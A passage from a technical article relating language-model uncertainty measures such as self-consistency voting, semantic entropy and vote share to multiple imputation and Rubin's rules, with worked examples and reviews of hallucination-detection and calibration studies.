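Token probabilities can change the result. Suppose the ten answers used four wordings: "1931" with a probability of 0.30, "Born in 1931" with 0.15, "1933" with 0.24 and "1929" with 0.06. Grouped by year, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.24 and 0.06. Dividing each by their total, 0.75, gives 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, for an entropy of 0.87. The discrete entropy was higher because 1929 happened to come up twice in ten samples despite its low probability.

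McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two versions gave almost identical group probabilities on average. Token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning was over-represented in the sample.

### Three summaries of the same samples

Because years are numbers, the ten answers also have a mean and a variance. Van Buuren points out that Rubin's rules apply directly to numeric answers. The pooled estimate is 1931.2, and the between variance is

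B = [5 × 0.2² + 3 × 1.8² + 2 × 2.2²]/9 = 2.18.

As with the painter's age, the within variance U is 0, so the total variance is T = 1.1 × 2.18 = 2.40 and the standard error is 1.55 years. Rubin's 95% interval for ten draws runs from about 1928 to 1935, again assuming a well-calibrated model.

Other sets of ten answers show what each summary leaves out.

| Ten sampled years | Vote (share) | Entropy | Pooled mean | B |
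|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 five times, 1933 three times, 1929 twice | 1931 (0.5) | 1.03 | 1931.2 | 2.18 |
| 1931 five times, 1975 three times, 1890 twice | 1931 (0.5) | 1.03 | 1936.0 | 991 |
| 1931 five times; 1928, 1929, 1930, 1932 and 1933 once each | 1931 (0.5) | 1.50 | 1930.7 | 2.01 |
| 1929 five times, 1933 five times | tie (0.5) | 0.69 | 1931.0 | 4.44 |

Like single imputation, the vote gives a single year. Reporting only "1931" discards the spread among the ten samples. Even the vote share doesn't show how the other half of the votes were distributed, so the first and third sets look the same.

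Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It is 1.03 for both the first and second sets, although the answers span four years in the first and 85 in the second. A curator who only wants to know which generation the sculptor belonged to can tell from the first set but not from the second. For a cataloguer who needs the exact year, the two sets are equally uncertain, so entropy is the better measure.

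The pooled mean may be an answer that the model never gave. It can be 1931.2, which is not a year, and in the last set it is 1931 although every sample was 1929 or 1933. This is harmless when the estimand is an average over many people, for which Rubin's rules are well suited, but it can be misleading when somebody wants one person's birth year. Birthplaces cannot be pooled this way because they have no mean.

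### How many samples are enough?

The number of samples needed depends on what they are for. Wang and colleagues used 40 per question but found that 5 or 10 gave most of the improvement in accuracy. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), voting on trivia questions improved little beyond eight samples.

A vote needs more samples when the leading answers are close. If the model gives three answers about the sculptor with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most likely answer, 1931, wins outright in 66% of sets of ten samples and in about 90% of sets of forty. Benchmark accuracy can level off with fewer samples because many questions have a clearer favourite.

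Estimating the vote share is harder than finding the winner. The standard error of a share p from m samples is √[p(1 − p)/m]. With ten samples and a share of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16, so the model's actual probability for 1931 could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Forty samples halve the standard error to 0.08.

Entropy estimates from few samples are also too low on average. If the sculptor's three years have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true entropy is 1.03, but the estimate from ten samples averages 0.92. This is because chance makes the sampled shares more uneven than the underlying probabilities, and an answer that never comes up adds nothing to the sum.

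The shortfall can be large when there are many possible answers. A model that gives all 365 possible birthdays equal probability has an entropy of 5.90, but the entropy calculated from ten samples can't exceed log 10, or 2.30. Rubin's between variance doesn't have this bias, because dividing by m − 1 instead of m makes it correct on average for two or more independent draws.

McCabe and colleagues show that ten samples can miss a meaning even when there are only five. They assume the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. The rarest of the five should then appear 0.88 times on average in ten samples.

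A correction borrowed from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, rests on the method that Kalai and Vempala applied to training text. If f₁ of the n sampled answers came up exactly once, the estimated probability of everything unseen is f₁/n. When k different meanings have come up, the estimated total number is

kn/(n − f₁).

Suppose the ten samples contain 1931 five times, 1933 three times, and 1929 and 1934 once each. The estimated probability of unseen years is 2/10, and the estimated number of possible years is 4 × 10/8 = 5. To correct the entropy, the Chao–Shen estimator first multiplies each observed share by the estimated coverage, here 0.8, to leave some probability for unseen answers. It then gives more weight to rare answers to account for similar ones that the sample missed. This raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45.

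The count-based estimate of the number of meanings fails when all ten answers differ, because n − f₁ is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with an estimate based on how similar the answers are. They tested ten-sample estimates for five models on four data sets, using the entropy of 100 samples as the reference. The combined method had the smallest average squared error in every case. For Gemma 2 on biomedical questions, the error was 1.64 without correction, 0.96 with Chao–Shen and 0.78 with the combined method. Its errors were still substantial, and the reference is only an estimate.

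The bias matters less if the aim is only to rank questions by uncertainty, since an equal shortfall for every question would leave the ranking unchanged. But the shortfall grows with the number of possible answers, so it can hide differences among the most uncertain questions. It also makes an entropy threshold set for ten samples hard to reuse with twenty.

### Do high scores identify wrong answers?

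Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and one that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers to each question. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Counting the different meanings did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 different answers to questions it got right and 3.9 to those it got wrong.

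Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meanings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Discrete semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version.

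Newer comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 data sets, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 across four Llama and Qwen models. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's tokens are and needs no repeated sampling, scored 0.67 to 0.76. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other samples support or contradict the answer, scored 0.63 to 0.74 with the same five samples.

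One likely reason is that semantic entropy scores the question, while perplexity and SelfCheckGPT score one particular answer. If nine samples give 1931 and the answer shown to the user is 1929, the entropy is low, but comparing that answer with the samples would reveal the conflict. The small number of samples may also have hurt semantic entropy's results. Discrete entropy from five samples can take only seven values, so many questions get the same score.

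Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 methods on seven data sets, including financial questions and handwritten cheques. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Often all the sampled answers fell into one group, so the entropy was 0. They grouped answers by a similarity threshold instead of a test of implication, which may have merged answers that differed only in a figure or a name. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity without forming groups did much better on two data sets, scoring 0.75 rather than 0.49 on financial summaries and 0.77 rather than 0.50 on cheques.

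| Test | Models | Samples | Semantic entropy | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, 30 billion parameters | 10 | 0.77–0.83 | number of meanings, 0.66–0.79 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | 10 | 0.79 | entropy ignoring shared meanings, 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues, question answering | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | 5 | 0.59–0.66 | perplexity, 0.67–0.76 |
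| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 10, or 20 for cheques | 0.48–0.62 | variation in token confidence, 0.56–0.81 |

The last alternative in the table also uses repeated samples. It averages the token log-probabilities in each answer and measures how much this average varies across answers. The samples can therefore contain information about errors even when their meanings agree.

The rows are not a fair comparison between models because the questions and grouping methods differ. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) used nine samples and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and obtained AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 before any additional training. These results are closer to the original ones, which suggests that semantic entropy still works moderately well in settings like those it was designed for.

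More samples don't reliably improve detection. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and got the best average AUROC with 10, but the best number varied across data sets. The best temperature varied as well. Kuhn and colleagues had found 0.5 best, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details made little difference.

### Does weighting the votes help?

A vote counts every sample equally, and researchers have repeatedly tried to give more weight to the more trustworthy samples, mostly with small gains. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a plain vote over 16 samples answered 78.59% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence raised this to 79.05%, while picking the single most confident sample gave 77.75%. Choosing the right answer whenever any sample contained it would have given 87.19%, so weighting captured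 little of the possible improvement.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. With 256 reasoning paths per question, a vote weighted by the rank of each path's certainty reached 79.63%, while choosing the single most certain path reached 73.85%. Both methods used the same paths and certainty scores, so how often an answer appeared again provided information that confidence alone did not.

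The broadest test found no dependable benefit from weighting votes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared weighted and plain votes in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None of the weighted votes beat the plain vote after statistical correction. The two gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time they differed, weighting would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

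Another way to weight answers uses additional sampling. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each reasoning path short, lets the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. Suppose the correct answer has 40% of the votes and recurs 90% of the time, while a wrong answer has 60% and recurs 50% of the time. In a simplified version of the method, their weighted totals are 0.36 and 0.30, so the correct answer wins. This works only if correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, as they did in the paper's experiments.

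### Which parts of multiple imputation do the methods reproduce?

Both methods originated outside the theory of missing data. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on the idea that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. Semantic entropy adapts a standard measure of uncertainty for programs that sort inputs into classes. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives the full derivation and calls the result *aleatoric* semantic uncertainty.

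Both methods reproduce the first step of multiple imputation, filling the same gap several times with random draws. Self-consistency also combines the draws into one estimate, but it takes the most frequent value instead of the mean and attaches no variance to it. Semantic entropy doesn't pool the draws into an estimate. According to van Buuren, it corresponds to the between-imputation variance B when the answers are categories.

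Neither method has a counterpart to the within variance U. Van Buuren suggests that the token log-probability of a single answer could serve as U, but it would first have to be on the same scale as B. Until then, nobody can calculate a total variance T, or the share λ of it that is due to missing information.

Vote share is a pooled estimate, although Van Buuren also notes that it is not one of these variances. If we score each of the sculptor's ten answers as 1 when it is 1931 and 0 otherwise, Rubin's pooled estimate is 0.5, the vote share, and the between variance is (10/9) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28. Doing the same for 1933 and 1929 and adding the three variances gives 0.69, exactly the chance that two of the ten answers, picked at random, disagree.

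This gives categorical answers a measure of spread that follows from Rubin's formula and, unlike entropy, is correct on average even with few samples. With two samples, it is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, which is the check the *Nature* experiment used.

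## Does the spread of answers grow when information is removed?

In multiple imputation, the between variance B grows with the share of values that are missing. In the example with the 100 measurements, B is 0.11 with 10 missing values, 0.43 with 30 and 1.00 with 50. If a language model's sampled answers behave like imputations, they should also spread out more when the prompt contains less relevant information. Van Buuren proposes this as a standard for judging language models and tests it by showing a model less and less of a passage that contains the answer.

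### A passage as missing data

In the painter's report, the missing value was the birth year itself. Van Buuren instead treats the withheld part of a passage as the missing data and the correct answer as the estimand. In the museum's case, the missing data would then be the lost birth record, which would give the year.

| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|
| Estimand Q | Correct answer to the question |
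| Observed and missing data | Visible and withheld parts of the passage |
| Imputation model | The model's implicit distribution over the withheld text |
| Analysis model | The model's distribution over answers, given the whole passage |
| Estimate from each completed data set | Each sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate | Shares of the different answers |
| Within variance U | Token log-probability of an answer (not used) |
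| Between variance B | Entropy H of the sampled answers |
| Total variance T | Not estimated |
| Share λ due to missing data | Not estimated |

The imputation model and the analysis model have separate rows, but a language model does both jobs at once. If c is the visible text, z the withheld text and y an answer to the question q, then

P(y | c, q) = Σ P(z | c, q) P(y | c, z, q), summed over all possible z.

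A statistician draws z before analysing the completed data, so anyone can inspect the imputations, but a language model produces y without writing z down. The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, and a language model's probabilities need not be consistent. A researcher could check this by having the model write out the missing text and answer from it, then comparing the results with the model's direct answers. The experiment doesn't include this comparison.

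### Cutting the passage short

Van Buuren used SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are short phrases in an accompanying paragraph. The sample contained 400 paragraphs with one question each. The prompt included none of the paragraph, all of it, or the first 10, 30 or 50% of its characters. For each version of the prompt, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave ten answers of one to three words at temperature 0.7. Each answer came from a separate request, to keep the draws as independent as possible. A program calculated the accuracy, vote share and entropy of the ten answers.

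To measure how much a passage helps, van Buuren defines the *resolution ratio*. If H₀ is the entropy without any passage and H(α) is the entropy when the model sees a fraction α of it, the ratio is

ρ(α) = max(0, H₀ − H(α)) / H₀,

or 0 if H₀ is 0. It needs only two sets of samples and no knowledge of the correct answer.

One question asks for the theme of Super Bowl 50, which was "Golden anniversary". With the full passage, every listed answer is correct. Without it, the paper lists "Celebration of Champions" twice and three other answers once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is

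H₀ = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.37 + 0.97 = 1.33,

as the paper reports. The full passage removes all of this entropy, so its resolution ratio is 1. A partial passage that left nine answers in agreement and one different would have an entropy of 0.33 and a ratio of 0.76.

Across all 400 questions, entropy rose at every step as the passage got shorter, as multiple imputation requires. It was 81% lower with the full passage than with no passage. The true increase in spread is probably larger, because entropy estimated from ten answers is too low on average, especially when many answers are possible.

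The entropy that remains with the full passage could stand in for the missing estimate of U, the within variance. U is the uncertainty that would exist without any gaps, and this entropy is closer to that than a token log-probability is. If H₀ also stands in for T, the ratio for the full passage has the form (T − U)/T, which is Rubin's λ. On this reading, about 81% of the uncertainty without a passage comes from the missing text. The match is only approximate, because λ averages over many imputed passages and the experiment has just the real one.

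### Questions on which the spread does not grow

The average hides large differences between questions. Van Buuren sorts them by how the model answered with the full passage and with none.

| Group | Full passage | No passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | all correct | all correct | 54 (13.5%) |
| Consistently wrong | all correct | the same wrong answer | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | all correct | answers differ | 175 (43.8%) |
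| Other | at least one wrong | any | 130 (32.5%) |

The paper doesn't define the last group, but the other three cover every question that the model always answered correctly with the full passage, so the last group must be the questions it didn't always answer correctly.

The memorized questions don't violate the standard, because the model didn't need the passage to answer them. It had already learned, for example, that the Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. The questions it consistently got wrong without the passage do appear to violate the standard. On 95 questions, the model was always right with the passage and unanimous without it, and on 41 of these (43%) the unanimous answer was wrong. The resolution ratio is 0 for these 41 questions, as it is for the memorized ones, even though the passage changed every answer from wrong to right.

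Some of these errors may come from the questions. When the model was asked what "AFC" stands for, with no passage about American football, it answered "Asian Football Confederation", a real organisation with those initials. Removing the passage made the question ambiguous, and the model consistently chose a meaning that the grader counted as wrong.

### Is entropy better than vote share?

Van Buuren concludes that entropy responds to missing information but that vote share does not respond enough. On 148 questions where the passage mattered a great deal, accuracy fell to 0.05 without it, while the vote share was still 0.52. The vote share was therefore far too high to use as the probability of a correct answer.

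But the vote share also fell, from 1.00 to 0.52. It started at 1.00 because this subset included only questions with an entropy of at most 0.05 with the full passage. Even one different answer in ten gives an entropy of 0.33, so all ten answers had to agree. Entropy can't fail the same test, because it isn't a probability and can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 0.05.

The subset was also certain to show a large rise in entropy, because it includes only questions whose accuracy fell by at least 0.6 and whose entropy without the passage was at least 0.5. Van Buuren acknowledges this and therefore treats the full sample as the main evidence.

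For the full sample, the paper fits a curve that predicts each question's accuracy from either measure and reports R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve explains.

| Share of passage shown | R² of vote share | R² of entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.057 |

Entropy does better each time, and the differences in the subset are similar, at 0.046 to 0.055. The differences are small, and even entropy leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. With 400 questions, an R² of 0.24 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The difference between two measures of the same answers is estimated more precisely than that, but the paper gives no interval for it.

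A small difference is expected, since both measures summarise the same ten answers. When there are only two different answers, each measure can be calculated from the other. Entropy adds information only when there are three or more different answers, because it also depends on how the minority answers are split, as it did for the sculptor's birth years.

The paper also shows that, in the subset, accuracy rises steadily with the resolution ratio but not with vote share. The ratio has an advantage in this comparison because it uses twenty answers per question, ten with the passage and ten without, while vote share uses only ten.

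Evidence from other models is more favorable to vote share. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 more clues during a conversation. Confidence based on self-consistency was usually the best calibrated of the methods it compared. Vote share also responds to missing information, so the reason to prefer entropy is that it uses slightly more of the sample.

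### Removing text and removing information

Cutting half of a paragraph may leave the answer in the other half. The standard concerns missing information, so an experiment that removes only redundant text cannot test it.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from 6. With fewer frames, the average probability of the chosen option barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.876, and the entropy over the five options fell slightly. (For one-letter answers, the entropy of repeated samples approaches this value as the number of samples grows.) Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence. But accuracy under the same prompt fell only from 82.4% to 81.3%, so the missing frames had contained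 little that the model needed. When the model was given only the first half of each video, accuracy fell further, to 77.3%, and entropy rose, though only from 0.298 to 0.319 of its maximum.

Something similar can happen with text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) degraded five retrieved passages but kept those containing the answer. Among the answers the model gave, the share that matched the reference fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

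In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) mostly kept the number of paragraphs in the prompt constant and changed their content. Many of their questions need three facts, often in sequence. One asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator, so the model must establish that the religion is Islam, that the convert was Ali, and whom Ali appointed. One version of each prompt contained only the question. All the others had three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any that the researchers left out. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers measured how sufficient the evidence was for that model.

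Li and colleagues also asked the model, before it answered, whether it had enough information, and recorded the probability it gave to "answer now" instead of "seek more information". With the first two facts but not the third, Qwen3.5-9B gave "answer now" a probability of 0.71, although only 6% of its answers were correct. Its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. After the researchers trained the model to predict its own success rate, it gave "answer now" a probability of 0.16 with the same two facts.

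Newer and larger models erred in different directions. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three of the paper's data sets, while Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three. In all of these models, confidence responded only weakly to the evidence. On the three-fact questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was only 0.27 to 0.43 across the four models tested, and training raised it to between 0.61 and 0.72.

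A model can be calibrated even if its confidence does not respond to the evidence. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time without a key document and 90% of the time with it. A confidence of 0.5 in both cases is perfectly calibrated on average, because half of the answers are correct, but it differs from the model's accuracy by 0.4 in each case. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error always splits into the error in the average confidence for a problem and the error in how confidence changes with the evidence. Van Buuren's standard concerns the second part, which ordinary calibration tests can miss.

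### Irrelevant text can make answers agree

Van Buuren compares prompts with a passage to prompts without one, so some of the fall in entropy could come from adding any text to the prompt. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) controlled for this in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 with no document, with an irrelevant document and with a document that contained the answer. The questions came from PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity.

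| Model | Semantic entropy, no document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |

The values are high because the researchers used the unweighted formula from 2023. For Llama 2, the irrelevant document produced 29% of the fall that the relevant document produced, compared with 80% for Mistral. A resolution ratio calculated for Mistral would therefore make the irrelevant document appear to resolve a good deal of uncertainty.

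The fall seems to come from questions on which the irrelevant document changed the answer. Where Llama 2's main answer stayed the same, semantic entropy rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.32. Where the answer changed, the model may often have copied a name from the document or repeatedly replied that the document did not help, either of which would make the samples agree. Entropy also fell when a retrieved document turned a correct answer into a wrong one, from 4.15 to 3.55 for Llama 2 with a standard keyword search.

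Both models are old and small, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text. Even so, a more careful version of the resolution ratio would take its baseline from prompts with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from observations that arrived one at a time. Their confidence did not rise steadily, and the same observations in a different order could lead to a different final result. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for this task, reaches the same final state whatever the order.

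### Stated confidence in newer models

Asking a model how confident it is takes less computation than sampling ten answers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested whether stated confidence falls when the correct answer is removed. They took 500 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The average stated confidence of GPT-4o-mini, the model in van Buuren's experiment, fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. GPT-5's fell further, from 0.81 to 0.69, but it chose the new option only 19% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-4o-mini.

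The new option was not quite true, however, because the description of the patient was unchanged and may have been sufficient. Only the correct answer was missing from the list. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models handle a question with no correct option than of how they handle missing clinical information. It also used one answer per question at temperature 0, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's sampled answers would have spread out.

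Van Buuren's exact design is hard to repeat on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because they reject requests that set the temperature. A researcher could still draw ten answers under the developer's default settings and compare the entropy with and without a passage.

### Is softmax to blame?

Van Buuren suggests that softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, may cause overconfidence when context is missing. On this account, softmax concentrates probability on the most likely answer even when the prompt contains little information about it.

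The mathematics doesn't support this. Softmax gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is its score. If all the scores are equal, all the probabilities are equal. To produce any other distribution without zeros, the model only has to set each score to the logarithm of the desired probability. Softmax can therefore express complete uncertainty about the painter's birth year as easily as near-certainty. When the probabilities are too concentrated, the cause is the scores, which depend on training.

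Tests of trained models are consistent with this. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of 45 pretrained checkpoints, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34% of its original value. The models therefore had little general overconfidence to correct, even though they all use softmax. Good average calibration could still hide overconfidence in cases where context is missing.

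The temperature is a more direct explanation for some of the agreement in the experiment. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At temperature 1, ten samples all give the first answer 35% of the time. At 0.7, that answer's probability rises to 0.96, and all ten samples give it 65% of the time. Post-training may also contribute, since it can disrupt a base model's calibration, and gpt-4o-mini has been post-trained.

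As an alternative to softmax, van Buuren proposes a method modelled on *predictive mean matching*. To fill an ozone gap with predictive mean matching, a statistician predicts the reading for that day, finds a few days with known readings and similar predictions (the donors), and copies the actual reading from one of them at random. In van Buuren's example, a model asked for a person's eye colour would draw from the whole population; given the hair colour as well, it would draw from a narrower pool. Van Buuren reports no test of the idea in the paper.

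A statistician's donors are records in a data set, but van Buuren's would be implicit in what the model has learned. A program that samples text from the model can reach that knowledge only through the next-token probabilities, so drawing from an implicit pool would mean using softmax again. Using actual records as donors would avoid this. The museum could collect records of Tuscan painters whose birth years and first large commissions are both documented, choose the painters most similar to its own, and draw from their ages at those commissions. Draws of 22, 27, 31 and 36 would put the birth between 1444 and 1458. The method needs comparable cases, which are much harder to identify for the theme of Super Bowl 50.

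## Is sampling one model many times proper multiple imputation?

Multiple imputation gives correct intervals only if the random draws reflect all the uncertainty caused by the missing data. Rubin called imputation with this property *proper*. Draws can vary a good deal and still understate the uncertainty, because the analyst's estimate of the imputation model may be slightly wrong. A language model answers every repetition of a question with the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so its sampled answers might understate the uncertainty in the same way.

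### Predicting, adding noise and redrawing the line

*How to generate multiple imputations*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, explains the problem with a record of household gas use. In 1960 and 1961, a Mr Whiteside of the UK Building Research Station noted the weekly gas consumption and average outdoor temperature at his own house. Suppose that the gas reading is missing for one week with an average temperature of 5 °C. A regression on the other weeks gives the line

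gas = 5.49 − 0.29 × temperature,

with gas in thousands of cubic feet.

The analyst can fill in the prediction, 5.49 − 0.29 × 5 = 4.04. This is regression imputation, and repeating it gives 4.04 every time, so the between-imputation variance B is 0.

Stochastic regression imputation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.86, which matches the scatter of the observed weeks around the line. About two thirds of the imputed values then lie between 3.18 and 4.90.

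This still treats the line as known. Another sample of weeks would have given a slightly different intercept, slope and scatter. To include that uncertainty, the analyst draws a new line for each imputation and then adds noise to its prediction. Bayesian methods draw the line from its posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible line is given the data. Bootstrap methods resample the observed weeks and fit the line again.

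Redrawing the line hardly matters for a single week. The other 55 weeks in the record have an average temperature close to 5 °C, so the standard error of the line's height at 5 °C is about 0.86/√55 = 0.116. Redrawing the line therefore raises the standard deviation of the imputed value only from 0.860 to 0.868.

Suppose instead that 100 additional weeks at 5 °C are missing and the analyst wants their average. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 0.86/√100 = 0.086, but an error in the line remains because it affects all 100 weeks in the same way. The correct standard deviation is √(0.086² + 0.116²) = 0.144, so an analyst who never redraws the line understates it by 40%.

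### Rubin's conditions

To state the requirement exactly, imagine that the complete sample Y stays fixed while chance decides, over and over, which of its values go missing. Let Q₀ and U₀ be the estimate and the squared standard error that the analyst would get from the complete sample. According to *Why and when multiple imputation works*, imputation is *confidence proper*, which is enough for valid intervals in practice, if three conditions hold approximately with many imputations:

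- The pooled estimate Q equals the complete-sample estimate on average: E(Q | Y) = Q₀.
- The within variance U equals the complete-sample variance on average: E(U | Y) = U₀.
- The between variance is large enough on average: (1 + 1/m) E(B | Y) ≥ V(Q | Y), where V(Q | Y) is the variance of the pooled estimate as different values go missing.

In the example of 100 measurements with 30 missing and a standard deviation of 10, noise alone fails the last condition. The pooled mean has a variance of 0.43 across the possible sets of 30 missing values. If the analyst draws all imputations from a normal distribution with a fixed mean, B is only 30 × 10²/100² = 0.30. Drawing a new mean for each completed copy adds the remaining 0.13.

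Fixing the mean understates the total variance more as the number of gaps grows. With 30 gaps, the total is 1.30 instead of 1.43, and a nominal 95% interval still covers the estimand about 94% of the time. With 90 gaps, the total is 1.90 instead of 10, and coverage falls to about 61%.

A small simulation in *Validating multiple-imputation properness* (Templ, 2026), with 30% of outcomes missing, fits this pattern. The average pooled standard error of a regression slope was 0.130 with both noise and bootstrap resampling, but 0.093 without the noise. When the imputations came from randomly chosen donors, removing the bootstrap lowered it only from 0.129 to 0.120. The simulation had only 12 runs per method, too few to measure coverage.

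Drawing the parameters does not guarantee that imputation is proper. Nielsen (2003) showed in *Proper and Improper Multiple Imputation* that Bayesian multiple imputation is not proper in general, and argued that it is inefficient even when it is proper. A procedure can also be proper for one estimand and improper for another.

### Fixed weights and unknown facts

A language model's weights seem analogous to the regression line. When the museum asks ten times for the painter's birth year, random decoding adds new noise each time, but the weights stay the same. Another training run, with the same text in a different order, would have produced different weights and perhaps different probabilities for 1460 and 1440. Repeated sampling from one model omits this variation, so on this view its between-imputation variance is too small.

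The best reply is that fixed weights do not imply a fixed guess about the unknown. Suppose a program has to predict tosses of bent coins. Each coin has its own bias, meaning its probability p of landing heads, and across coins the biases follow a Beta(2,2) distribution. Its density is 6p(1 − p), its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.22. After h heads in n tosses of one coin, the best possible probability for heads on the next toss is

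(h + 2)/(n + 4).

A program trained on many such sequences can learn this formula and apply it with weights that never change. Its prediction averages over every bias the coin might have, even though the program stores no value for the current coin's bias. A draw from that prediction comes from the *posterior predictive distribution*, the distribution of an unseen value given the data, averaged over all plausible parameter values. Proper imputation requires draws of this kind. The coin's unknown bias corresponds to the unknown regression line, and the program's weights correspond to the statistician's method of sampling lines.

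In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) make this argument for sequence models in general and trace it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Their result requires the model to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the items in a sequence doesn't change its probability. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, don't have this property by default because they use the position of each item.

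### One missing toss and a hundred

Fixing a new coin's bias at 0.5 and averaging over all biases both give a 0.5 probability of heads on a single toss, so a reader could not tell from any number of separate draws which method produced them.

The methods differ when several missing tosses come from the same coin. With the bias fixed at 0.5, the mean of n tosses has a variance of 0.25/n. If the tosses are a joint draw, with one unknown bias for all of them, the variance is

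0.05 + 0.20/n.

The term 0.05 is the variance of the bias itself, and more tosses do not reduce it.

| Missing tosses | Standard deviation of their mean, bias fixed | Standard deviation, joint draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With 100 missing tosses, an analyst who fixes the bias expects between 40 and 60 heads, while one who draws the tosses jointly allows for roughly 10 to 90.

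Repeated sampling can therefore be adequate for one missing fact but badly wrong for several related ones. If the model's probabilities for the painter's birth year are posterior predictive probabilities, ten separate answers are ten valid imputations. But suppose the museum wants the average age of 100 painters at their first commission and asks about each in a separate request. Each age has a standard deviation of 7.1 years, so the average of 100 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.7 years. If half of the variance comes from something all the painters share, such as an unknown local custom about when a painter could take commissions, the standard deviation of the average should be about 5 years. To reflect this shared uncertainty, the model would have to fill in all 100 ages in one output, with each age depending on those before it, and then start again for the next completed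 copy.

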